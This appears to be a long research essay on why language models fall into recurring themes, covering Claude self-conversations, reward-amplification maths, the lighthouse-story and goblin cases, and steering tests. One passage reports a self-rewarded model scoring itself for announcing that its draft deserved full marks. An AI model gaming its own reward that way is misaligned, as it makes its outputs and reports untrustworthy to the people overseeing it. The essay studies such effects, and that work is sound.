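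Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The size of this drop may depend on how topics are labeled, because the uncertainty Mythos Preview talked about was mostly about its own experience. In a sample opening, it asked the other copy what its experience was like at that moment. Claude Opus 4 had opened a conversation by asking what kind of consciousness or experience the other copy had. A single label for "the model's inner life" might cover both conversations and show a much smaller change between generations. It therefore helps to fix the labels in advance and publish examples of each.

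The setup may also explain the most common ending for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that in ordinary chats the model tends to wind conversations down earlier than users expect, even when the topic seems pleasant. Two copies with this habit will soon start saying goodbye, but the software prompts each of them for another message until turn 30, and neither can end the conversation sooner. The habit and the forced turns would together be enough to produce this ending. In one conversation, the copies wrote a sonnet together, said farewell, and then kept exchanging emoji and last words.

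Anthropic describes distinct "personalities" but says it is unclear when to treat them as more than "trained stylistic tendencies". It also found that the models lacked direction when they had no outside objective. Some conversations began with a small task that the copies had invented, but within a few turns the copies drifted away from it and toward an ending or a loop. That is mild evidence against a drive to do the invented tasks, since a model with such a drive should have kept at them for longer. It doesn't rule out a drive toward something else.

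Mythos Preview also kept to one subject more in some settings than in others. When a user sent only "hi" over and over, the model's replies showed confusion for about seven turns. It then usually made up something entertaining, such as a serial story with a cast of animals, which could run for 50 to 100 turns. The stories differed between conversations but often touched on loneliness or a wish to be heard, a theme that the user practically supplies by never saying anything but "hi".

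Anthropic's anecdotes include smaller recurring themes. Mythos Preview brought up Mark Fisher, a British cultural theorist, in several unrelated conversations about philosophy, and when users asked for more, it replied with comments like "I was hoping you'd ask about Fisher." It also returned to the philosopher Thomas Nagel and his 1974 essay on what it is like to be a bat. Researchers also found Nagel in the model's internal activity during discussions of consciousness.

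People often say "I was hoping you'd ask" when asked about a favorite subject, so the model had plenty of examples to learn from. Anthropic doesn't report how many philosophy conversations mentioned neither man. Nagel's essay is one of the best-known works on consciousness, and a philosophy student might cite it just as often. Measuring how often the theme recurs would require counting mentions across several hundred conversations, inside and outside philosophy, and doing the same for other models.

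Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, list no section on self-conversations and do not update the earlier figures. The September card reports that Mythos 5.1's most frequent concern about its circumstances is whether its self-reports are valid. This resembles the uncertainty in the April conversations, although an interview about a model's circumstances invites that worry more directly than an open-ended chat does.

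### How a slight bias takes over a conversation

Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* suggests that the spiritual talk comes from a bias so small that it normally goes unnoticed. If someone asks Claude about flatworm genetics, the answer has no detectable spiritual content. But when two copies of Claude talk to each other, each copy's output becomes the other's input, and the bias can build up over many exchanges.

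A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that on each turn, a conversation outside the theme has a probability a of entering it, and a conversation inside the theme has a probability b of leaving. If every conversation starts outside, the share inside after n turns is

a/(a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ]

If a is 3 percent and b is 0.5 percent, the share is 3 percent after one turn, 26 percent after ten and 56 percent after 30, and eventually levels off at about 86 percent. Someone who read only one-turn conversations would hardly notice the theme, even though it is present in most conversations at turn 30.

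Conversations between two copies stay on the theme largely because the probability of leaving it is low. Talk of consciousness makes more of it likely, and the other copy has the same bias and no reason to change the subject. Human users often have one. If a user's questions raised the probability of leaving to 30 percent per turn, only about 9 percent of conversations would be on the theme at turn 30. The same model could therefore seem obsessed with consciousness when talking to itself but ordinary when working with users.

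The calculation also shows how conversation magnifies small differences. With the probability of leaving still at 0.5 percent, halving the probability of entering to 1.5 percent gives a share of 34 percent at turn 30, and doubling it to 6 percent gives 80 percent. The real probabilities will change during a conversation, so these figures are only a guide. Observers would learn more if they recorded when a theme first appeared and how often it went away, as well as where the conversation ended.

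### Patterns in other companies' models

In February 2026, researchers ran 30-turn self-conversations on models from several companies, using five opening prompts for each model. The patterns were roughly consistent across prompts but differed between models. Two copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design procedures and then keep revising them. Grok 4.1 Fast produced frantic runs of physics terms and exclamations. Many of the Claude conversations turned into long goodbyes.

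All five prompts were similarly relaxed in tone, with phrases like "Explore freely", so they were a weak test of whether the patterns depended on the prompt. In a more informative run, GPT-5.2 was told to talk about climbing. The conversation started normally, moved on to how different gyms grade their routes, and ended with the two copies of the model repeating the same pair of slogans to each other. So the tendency toward tidy formulas did not depend on an open-ended subject, and it persisted to some extent even in a run where the model's usual activity was forbidden.

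The researchers also tested copies of Olmo saved at different points in training. Copies from supervised fine-tuning often repeated stock assistant phrases, and at one point in that stage all the conversations ended up repeating word for word. After preference training, the conversations were more varied and included a programming tutorial and a fantasy story whose plot advanced. Early in reward training, they covered physics and gene editing. By step 2,300, four out of five conversations had turned into short, serene messages about being present, compared with two out of five for the released model.

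With only five conversations at each point, the difference between four and two could easily be chance. The contrast with the supervised stage is much clearer. The result also differs from what Karouzos and colleagues found for single responses, where preference training reduced variety. A model can apparently become less varied in its first replies while getting better at keeping a long conversation moving.

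The Olmo loops make the other attractor states seem less mysterious. Few people would think that two copies endlessly thanking each other in identical words are pursuing a goal. The same setup produced both these loops and the more meaningful patterns, so a conversation settling into a pattern is weak evidence that the model was trying to reach it.

### Debates on assigned topics

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates with seven models on 20 controversial topics. In each debate, one participant supported a proposal and the other opposed it. They used software to convert every message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for each topic so that the remaining differences reflected the models more than the topic.

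When a model debated a copy of itself, the debates started in much the same place for every model, then diverged, with each model tending to finish in its own region. The pattern held when both copies had a neutral role, and when Ko and Geiping repeated some of the debates with three random seeds.

One of their measures is weaker than it looks, however. For each model, they take the average squared distance between its endings and those of its nearest neighbor, then divide by the spread of the model's own endings. They treat a score above 1 as a sign that the regions are separate, and the scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. But the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the sum of their spreads plus the squared distance between their centers. The score therefore can't fall below 1, and two models with identical endings would score 2. The evidence for separate regions has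 to come from the repeated debates and from what the models wrote.

A judging model scored each turn from 0 to 1 on several traits. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.33 for commenting on the conversation itself, and Qwen 3.5 came next with 0.12. Anthropic had found that the conversation itself was the main topic in half of Haiku 4.5's open-ended self-conversations. The two teams used very different prompts, so their agreement is good evidence that the tendency comes from the model and not just from one prompt.

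Ko and Geiping also paired different models and measured how far each one moved toward its partner's usual ending. A score of 0 means the model ended where it does when talking to a copy of itself, and 1 means it ended where its partner usually does. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 0.27. Models that talked to Haiku began commenting on the conversation more often.

This could look like Haiku is steering others toward a subject it favors, but a strong fixed default would have the same effect. Haiku would keep commenting on the conversation because its partner's messages barely changed its output, and the partner would pick up the habit because it continues the text it receives. To distinguish the two explanations, one would need to know whether Haiku changes its approach when a partner doesn't take up the subject.

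Not all leanings grow over a conversation. Ko and Geiping had the models report their position on the topic after each turn, using a five-point scale. In the neutral debates, Grok 4.1 settled on a more supportive position and Claude Haiku stayed below the midpoint, but the models didn't simply become more and more extreme. Whether a bias builds up seems to depend on the kind of bias.

### What a model does with free choice

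Some people think a model's conversations with itself are the best place to look for its preferences. No user chooses the subject, and the other participant is a copy, so only the model determines where the conversation goes. If GPT-5.2 keeps ending up on engineering and Claude Sonnet 4 on consciousness, those may be the subjects they prefer. We make a similar inference about people from how they spend a free Saturday.

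But a conversation can end up on a theme without anything having aimed for it, because small local biases can add up. People who walk through thick fog without landmarks often go in circles, though nobody intends it, because small errors in direction accumulate. In the calculation above, 56 percent of conversations were inside the theme by turn 30, and nothing in it represented the theme as a goal.

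These experiments also give a model less choice than a person has in their free time. A model in a self-conversation can only write another message to a copy of itself, and in most of these experiments it can't stop. The sea model may have had more options in its free time, but the observer would need to check.

To help distinguish a preference from a local bias, a researcher can wait until a conversation has reached its usual theme, change the subject, and count the turns until the theme returns. A model with a preference might find a connection from almost any new subject and return within two or three turns. If the cause is a local bias, the return should take about as long as the theme took to appear in the first place, or somewhat less, because the earlier messages are still part of the text. The researcher can allow for that effect by giving the same messages to a different model and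 measuring how quickly it returns to the theme.

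## How training produces a recurring theme

Suppose the sea model's base version sets 2 percent of its stories at sea, too few to call a theme. If sea stories score even slightly better than other stories, reward training can raise that share to 98 percent without anyone having wanted more of them.

### How a small advantage in reward grows

Developers rarely let a model maximize reward alone, because it may find strange text that happens to score well. They usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which I'll take to be the base model. Training then maximizes

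average reward − (1/β) × KL(new model ‖ base model)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the base model's. It is zero when the two models are identical. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

To see what this does to a theme, sort all stories into sea stories and other stories, and suppose that every story of the same kind earns the same reward. Let q be the base model's share of sea stories, p the new model's share, and r₁ and r₀ the rewards for sea stories and other stories. Training maximizes

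p r₁ + (1 − p) r₀ − (1/β) [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

At the best value of p, the slope of this expression is zero. Setting the slope to zero and rearranging gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × exp(β(r₁ − r₀))

Training multiplies the odds of a sea story by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward gap. Likewise, the new probability of a single response is proportional to its base probability times exp(β × reward). Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) use this result in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* to explain how training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference.

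For example, suppose that people who compare a sea story with another story choose the sea story 55 percent of the time. The usual statistical model of such comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the reward gap equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the base model writes sea stories 2 percent of the time, the new share depends on β:

| β | β × reward gap | Odds multiplied by | New share of sea stories |
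|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 7.4 | 13% |
| 25 | 5 | 148 | 75% |
| 40 | 8 | 2,981 | 98% |

Raters who were almost evenly divided have produced a model that writes about little else.

Real penalties can be much weaker than these. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty strength of 0.001 as common, which corresponds to a β of 1,000. (The paper uses β for the penalty strength itself, which is one divided by the β used here.) At that strength, if two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the one with the higher reward ends up more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

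The formula predicts the share a theme would have if training ran until nothing more could improve. Real training stops earlier, so the actual share may be well below that.

### Collapse by design

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that mode collapse can result from the problem developers set for reward training. If the best solution to that problem is narrow, a perfect optimizer will only reach it more reliably. People often treat mode collapse as a malfunction instead, to be fixed with better exploration or a better optimizer.

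When two responses earn the same reward, exp(β × reward) is the same for both, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the base model. If a base model writes twenty sea stories for every desert story and raters like both equally, the trained model will still write them at a ratio of twenty to one.

Training can make a rare response more probable than a common one if the rare response has a higher reward and the penalty is weak enough. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, one response had a base probability of about 1.7 percent and a reward of 0.75, while another had a base probability of about 0.26 percent and a reward of 1.0. The rarer response became the more probable one once the penalty strength fell below about 0.13. A developer could therefore change which theme the model favors by adjusting only the penalty strength.

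GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to answer with either 1 or 2, giving both answers the same reward. Across a range of penalties and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving only one answer, usually 1, which it had favored from the start. The formula predicts that the original ratio between the answers should stay the same, so it explains the lean toward 1 but not why the other answer disappeared. A likely reason is that whichever answer happens to come up more often early in training gets reinforced more, which makes it come up even more often.

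A theme may have no particular source in the data. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, had a small Qwen model rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as rewards. Zhong did 60 runs, 30 with each of two rating questions. Every run used the same training prompts in the same order, but the resulting models all differed somewhat. Some claimed humanlike feelings, some professed love for the universe, and one rewarded itself for announcing that its draft deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project, and a model that sets its own reward is unusually free to drift. Still, someone who saw only the universe-loving model might have wrongly assumed that particular documents made it that way.

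*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula but concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse rather than permitting it, because every response the base model could produce keeps some probability. The disagreement is about what "collapse" means. A model that writes about the sea 98 percent of the time can still write about deserts, but someone who reads forty of its stories has about a 45 percent chance of finding only the sea. I think *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the penalty's role more accurately. Maximizing average reward pushes the model to narrow its output, and the penalty only resists that push.

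How much narrowing happens in practice is less clear. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained another Qwen model on ordinary chat requests, two standard methods reduced the average number of distinct answers in a creativity test from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, both well within the margin of error. The better version of their own method, which adjusts rewards so that all good answers become equally likely, reached 4.62.

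### Raters who prefer familiar text

A theme grows in this way only if something gives it a higher reward. One candidate is typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this bias is a basic cause of mode collapse, and link it to psychological findings that people like what they have met before and trust what is easy to read.

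They model the reward as

reward = true usefulness + α × ln(base probability)

Here the base model's probability stands in for familiarity, and α measures how much raters care about it. Putting this into the reward formula gives

new probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × true usefulness)

Among equally useful responses, only the first factor matters. Raising probabilities to a power greater than one has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that training builds the change into the model. Suppose a base model chooses the sea 20 percent of the time and splits the rest equally among nine other topics. The sea's share rises to 36 percent if αβ is 1 and to about 87 percent if αβ is 4.

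*Verbalized Sampling* looks for the bias in real ratings using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a public dataset. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more familiar response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from one base model and 0.65 using those from another, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

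The evidence for some bias is good, but the size of the bias is hard to use in the formula because Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity per token, whereas the derivation uses the probability of the whole response. Equally correct responses also aren't necessarily equally useful. A familiar explanation may be clearer, in which case raters are right to prefer it.

Typicality bias also favors only text to which the base model already assigns high probability. It therefore more naturally explains why a model tells the same well-worn coffee joke every time than why it returns to a theme that is rare in ordinary text. Raters' other biases, including a liking for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, could reinforce such a theme. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, warns that such biases pass easily from the ratings to the finished model.

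### Which stage of training does the narrowing

A recurring theme can also arise without reward. A model that learns to imitate a narrow set of examples will become narrow too, as text-davinci-002 did. If 30 percent of the example stories have a lighthouse, a model that fits them perfectly will put a lighthouse in 30 percent of its stories.

Springer and colleagues found that models which fitted their examples more closely produced less varied stories, and that adding more examples reduced variety further. To find the cause, they placed labels for the topic and other features in front of each document during pretraining, so that a model learned to choose labels first and then write a matching text. During supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model on the example responses but blocked the learning signal for the choice of labels. In a 2.5-billion-parameter model, this closed about 85 percent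 of the gap in story variety between the fine-tuned and base models. Most of the loss in variety therefore came from the model learning what to write about, which the fine-tuning was not specifically meant to teach.

Fine-tuning can make a model's responses more varied as well as less. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's responses can be more or less varied than the target data, and that fine-tuning can bring them closer to it in either case.

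Researchers disagree about which stage of training matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites work that found little loss of variety in supervised fine-tuning and a large loss in preference training. Karouzos and colleagues found the reverse for the Think version of Olmo 3, and they attribute the difference more to its narrow set of training examples than to the method. If fine-tuning has already removed most of a model's variety, preference training has little left to remove.

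Their results for models that went straight from pretraining to reward training seem to conflict with the idea of collapse by design. These runs had no penalty, which should have made the narrowing as severe as possible, but the models narrowed very little. This is probably because the rewards had little to do with most of the test tasks. On creative writing, the models kept nearly all their variety, but a judging model preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time, so they hadn't improved either. Models rewarded for code that passed tests kept 88 percent of their variety overall, compared with 99 percent for models rewarded for following instructions. When the Instruct version went through reward training, it lost 37 percentage points of the base model's variety on grade-school math, where the reward checked the answer.

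The narrowing can be extreme by the end of post-training. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines prompts for which a model should choose evenly among several options. More than 94 percent of calls gave the same option. For some prompts, the raw scores of two options differed by more than 14, which makes the higher-scoring option more than a million times as likely as the other. Even at a temperature of 2, it would be about 1,100 times as likely. An observer who saw only the choices could easily mistake this for a firm preference.

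### Elias in the lighthouse

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (May 2026), Hamilton and Mimno tried to trace a theme back to its training data. They ran each of five short prompts, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", 1,000 times on each of four models. Of the resulting 20,000 stories, 88.3 percent contained at least one of 11 words. The words were three names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven occupations, including keeper and clockmaker, and "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2 percent of the stories. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56 percent of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

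The models shared the lighthouse but had different favorite names. These are the occurrences per million words:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |

Human writers don't favor these words. In a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels, "Elias" appears 2.7 times per million words, about 900 times less often than in the models' stories. The words are also rare in amateur fiction from Reddit and in the web text used to pretrain Olmo 3.

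Olmo 3's developers have published its training data, so Hamilton and Mimno could search its post-training examples as well. They found 78,958 stories there, many of them fan fiction or crude humor. Only 3,053, or just under 4 percent, contained any of the 11 words. The share was higher in the later stages:

| Stage | Stories | Share with one of the 11 words |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 3.0% |
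| Preference training | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reward training | 3,408 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno conclude that a small amount of data can have a disproportionate effect when a powerful training method amplifies it. They think the developers of all current models have probably used this preference data, which would explain why models from different companies share the theme. The reward formula shows that such amplification is possible, and it might also explain why the characters' names differ between models. If all four models drew on a common pool of stock characters, slight differences in training could have made Elias the most common name in one model and Mara in another.

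This evidence is incomplete because when a preference example paired an accepted story with a rejected one, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the accepted story. Preference training depends on the difference between the two. If the words appear in 8 percent of both accepted and rejected stories, the training doesn't push the model toward using them. If they appear in 8 percent of accepted stories but only 2 percent of rejected ones, it pushes the model strongly toward them.

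The paper's comparison of 4 percent with 88 percent may also exaggerate the mystery. Much of the training data consists of requests for a story about a particular subject, such as a cartoon character, and the stories follow those requests. The lighthouse might appear in far more than 4 percent of the training stories that answer a bare "Write a story", but the paper doesn't report that figure.

Another explanation they suggest is that models learn to avoid adult content and copyrighted characters and fall back on what remains. Stories about lighthouse keepers are safe on both counts. But for removal alone to raise their share from 4 percent to 88 percent, training would have to eliminate about 99.5 percent of all other stories, so avoidance probably isn't the whole explanation.

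Mozo Quesada and colleagues confirmed the pattern of recurring names in 20 models and four languages. They describe the lighthouse work as an end-to-end attribution to source documents. I'd call it only a strong lead, because nobody has yet retrained the model without the 3,053 stories and measured how often lighthouses still appear.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a habit of putting goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which began to show in GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

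The first real clue was that most mentions of goblins came from one of the personalities ChatGPT then let users choose. It was called Nerdy, and its instructions were to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy responses made up 2.5 percent of all responses but contained 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response, on average, as other responses.

The instructions explained some of this, but OpenAI suspected that training was making it worse. It used its coding agent Codex to compare two sets of outputs from reward training, those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and those for the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets examined.

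This doesn't show that the reward favored the words themselves. A response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was meant to favor playfulness. The distinction may not matter much for the model's habits, because if goblins regularly appear alongside whatever earns the reward, training will make them more common.

OpenAI tracked responses with and without the Nerdy instructions during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both, even though this reward was never applied to responses without the instructions. The same network produces both kinds of response, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more likely in one setting can easily do so in another. Dierking and colleagues saw similar spread in a controlled experiment. They used multiple-choice questions to train models to favor one side of a cultural disagreement,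 and the models then favored that side on topics absent from training and in free-form answers.

Goblins spread to ordinary answers as a side effect of training with the Nerdy reward in a different context. Someone who didn't know about that reward could have seen the goblins as good evidence of a drive, because the model kept mentioning them where nobody had asked for them and nothing had rewarded them.

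Reusing outputs probably strengthened the habit, since developers often use one model's responses as training examples for the next. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with other overused creatures such as raccoons and pigeons.

The penalty in the reward formula keeps a model close to its starting point, but in this kind of loop each new model starts from text that the previous one has already shifted. Suppose a theme begins at 2 percent and each generation gives it a β-weighted advantage of 2. Its share rises to 13 percent after one generation, 53 percent after two and 89 percent after three, although no single generation departs very far from the one before.

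OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy setting. OpenAI had to add an instruction in Codex telling it not to mention them. The April account therefore contains no result from a model trained without that cause. Its evidence is still stronger than the evidence in the lighthouse case, because it includes the rewards and tracks the habit as it grew.

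### Tracing a theme

The company that trained the sea model could investigate its theme in much the same way. It would first search the training data and count sea stories separately for each stage and source. The useful figure is how often the sea appears in responses to prompts that left the subject open. For preference data, the company should count rejected responses as well as accepted ones. It also needs a fair comparison, because frequency alone doesn't make something a habit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that technical writing has to repeat its terms, so a count means little until someone compares it with similar writing for a similar purpose.

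Next, the company would compare rewards for responses with and without the theme. OpenAI compared different responses to the same task. This is easy to do with existing records, but it doesn't separate the theme's effect from the effects of whatever tends to accompany it. Editing the theme out separates them better. For example, the company could reset 500 sea stories in a desert, changing as little else as possible, and score both versions. If the sea versions score higher on average, the sea setting raises the reward. If the scores are equal, the reward may depend on something else that sea stories often have, such as a solitary narrator.

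To find out when the theme grew, the company could give the same prompts to copies of the model saved at different points in training and look for the stage at which the sea began to appear much more often. A sharp rise during preference training would suggest that the preference data was the cause, although the cause could also lie in an earlier stage whose effect only became visible later. Outsiders who attempt this with a commercial model should record the date of every sample, because the model may change while its name stays the same. Wu and colleagues note that in September 2026 Xiaomi replaced one of its models with a less repetitive version under the same name.

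The best test is to remove the suspected source and train again. If the sea theme falls back to about 2 percent, the company has found a cause. It should also remove an equal amount of unrelated data in a separate run, in case any change would have had the same effect. Both versions need several runs with different random seeds, because Zhong's 60 runs suggest that a theme can appear or disappear by chance. Retraining a large model this many times is very expensive, so a company might repeat only the last stage or use a smaller model, though the result might not hold for the original model.

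### Whether a source in training rules out a drive

Someone who believes the model has a drive to write about the sea could accept every step of such an investigation and still object that any drive would have come from training too. Natural selection produced hunger, and nobody concludes that hungry people merely have a habit of eating. On this view, finding the reward behind the sea stories doesn't count against a drive to write them.

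The objection is correct that finding the source of a theme can't rule out a drive. The reward formula predicts how often a model will produce a response, but not how the model produces it. A model that mentioned goblins by rote would earn the same reward for the same sentence as a model that was trying to get goblins into the conversation.

But what the source rewarded can still help show whether the theme is a habit or a drive. The Nerdy reward scored the text of a response, so a simple habit of mentioning goblins was enough to earn whatever advantage they brought. An ability to find other ways to bring them up would have earned nothing extra. By contrast, a model rewarded for repairing broken programs faces different faults each time. No fixed series of edits will work for long, so training favors a model that can change its approach. If the sea theme came from a reward for getting reluctant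 readers interested in the sea by any available means, finding that source should make a drive more likely.

After forty pieces, the earlier estimate for the sea model was 22 percent for a drive and 78 percent for a fixed default. Suppose the company then finds a reward that simply favored sea stories. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that it would find such a reward 90 percent of the time if the theme were a fixed default and 60 percent of the time if it were a drive, since a drive might more often come from something complicated. The probability of a drive falls from 22 percent to about 16 percent, so a drive is less likely but still possible. If both figures were 90 percent, the probability wouldn't change.

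A well-traced source is enough to explain a recurring theme without assuming that the model has a goal. In the goblin case, the reward explains why the creatures were goblins rather than otters, and why they clustered in Nerdy responses. The spread between settings and the reuse of outputs explain much of the rest. Adding a drive would explain no further observation, so the repetition is no longer a reason to believe in one.

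However, the explanation has to account for how often the theme recurs. If a model writes only about the sea, finding a few sea stories in its training data would leave most of the theme unexplained, as the lighthouse search still does. Even a complete explanation of the repetition would explain only the repetition. If an editor kept rejecting the model's sea stories and the model began slipping tides and harbors into the crossword clues instead, a reward for sea stories would no longer be enough to explain its behavior.

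## Instructing the model to do something else

The easiest way to test the sea model is to ask it for a story set in a desert. This measures the model's steerability, or how well it produces a different response when explicitly told to. An observer can also ask for several stories at once, or ask the model to write as someone else, such as a retired tax inspector. The observer needs to run each request a few dozen times to compare the share of sea stories with the baseline rate.

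### Wording the request

"Write about a desert" is a better instruction than "don't write about the sea", because the second puts the sea into the text that the model continues. In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on prompts that named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The forbidden word usually became more likely, especially when the added text was about the same topic. One model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no such effect. The comparison prompts left out the whole instruction, so the effect may come from naming the word rather than forbidding it. Either way, a model told not to write about the sea may write about it more for reasons unrelated to a drive.

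A model can also avoid a word without avoiding the subject. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, give the example of a model that describes a kitchen without mentioning knives but still writes about chopping and cutting boards. They trained simple classifiers to detect concepts in the internal activity of a small Llama model. A forbidden concept was much easier to detect than one the prompt had never raised, even when the model avoided the word. The model's text also stayed closer in meaning to the forbidden concept. So a desert story full of gulls and salt spray should probably count as a partial return of the theme, but it would be weak evidence of a drive, because the same effect occurs with subjects nobody thinks the model has a drive to write about, such as white bears.

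Even a model that fully complies may only replace one default with another. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree." Models that avoided the most common answer mostly gave the same next answer. For example, 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. An earlier round asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit, and 44 percent of the answers were durian and 34 percent were rambutan. If the sea model responds to "write about something unusual" with a desert every time, it has switched to a second default and is still about as predictable as before.

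### Lists, probabilities and personas

Zhang and colleagues, who attribute mode collapse to raters' preference for familiar text, propose a remedy called verbalized sampling. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of one joke. A collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt, so a request for one joke produces a stock joke. When the prompt asks for a range of jokes, the most typical response is itself a range, which should resemble the variety in the pretraining data.

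In one example, a model was asked to continue a story from the words "Without a goodbye". When prompted for one story at a time, it kept writing about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, its stories were about an email from a friend moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ collapsing mid-song.

Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as ordinary requests did. Larger models benefited more. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on poems with Tulu 3, an open family of models with copies saved after each training stage. Their diversity score is 100 percent minus the average similarity in meaning between responses. The base model scored 45.4 percent. With ordinary requests, the score fell to 20.8 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8 percent after preference training.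 With verbalized sampling, it stayed at about 30 percent, roughly two thirds of the base model's score.

The probabilities may not be what helps. People rated how different pairs of responses were, from 1 for very similar to 4 for very dissimilar:

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

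A plain list accounts for nearly all of the improvement for jokes but almost none for stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a simple request for all the possible answers to short questions. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple request scored 92.8 percent for coverage, compared with 77.6 percent for the original verbalized sampling prompt. An observer should therefore try both a plain list and verbalized sampling.

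A request for five stories doesn't require the model to avoid the sea, so a model with a drive to write about the sea could set all five there and still do what the user asked. If it sets four of them elsewhere, that is slightly stronger evidence against a drive than obeying "write about a desert" is. The difference is small because a request for several stories suggests that they should differ.

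Changing the persona can show whether a theme appears across a model's personas or only in some of them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes training a small Qwen model to answer differently under numbered roles, with instructions as bare as "You are role 3". In 100 answers to "Name a shade of blue", the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before the training. So one network can have different defaults for different roles. If the sea disappears when the model writes as a tax inspector, the theme probably belongs to its usual persona, but this doesn't show whether the theme is a habit or a drive, because a persona could have either.

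### When training makes a model hard to steer

Training can weaken a model's ability to follow requests for something different, so the sea model might answer the request for a desert story with another lighthouse even if it has no drive to write about the sea. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared base and post-trained models from three families on tasks where the model had to adapt to new information in the prompt, such as predicting one person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. Post-training significantly reduced accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and increased it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability, it reduced accuracy in only 2 of 24.

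These models differed from their base versions in many ways at once. Dierking and colleagues isolated the cause by training models toward one side of a disagreement and testing them during training. They distinguish two effects. In default collapse, a model's responses concentrate on one perspective when the prompt doesn't ask for one. In steerability loss, explicit instructions to take another perspective work less well. A model can show default collapse without steerability loss. For example, an assistant might suggest recipes with meat by default but switch as soon as it learns that the user is vegan.

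The experiment used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers. The questions covered six dimensions from Geert Hofstede's research on national cultures:

| Dimension | One pole | Opposite pole |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Question authority | Defer to leaders |
| Individualism | Put the group first | Put personal goals first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Stay flexible | Plan in advance |
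| Achievement | Value care and cooperation | Value competition and status |
| Time orientation | Value tradition and the near term | Value future rewards |
| Indulgence | Practice restraint | Enjoy life |

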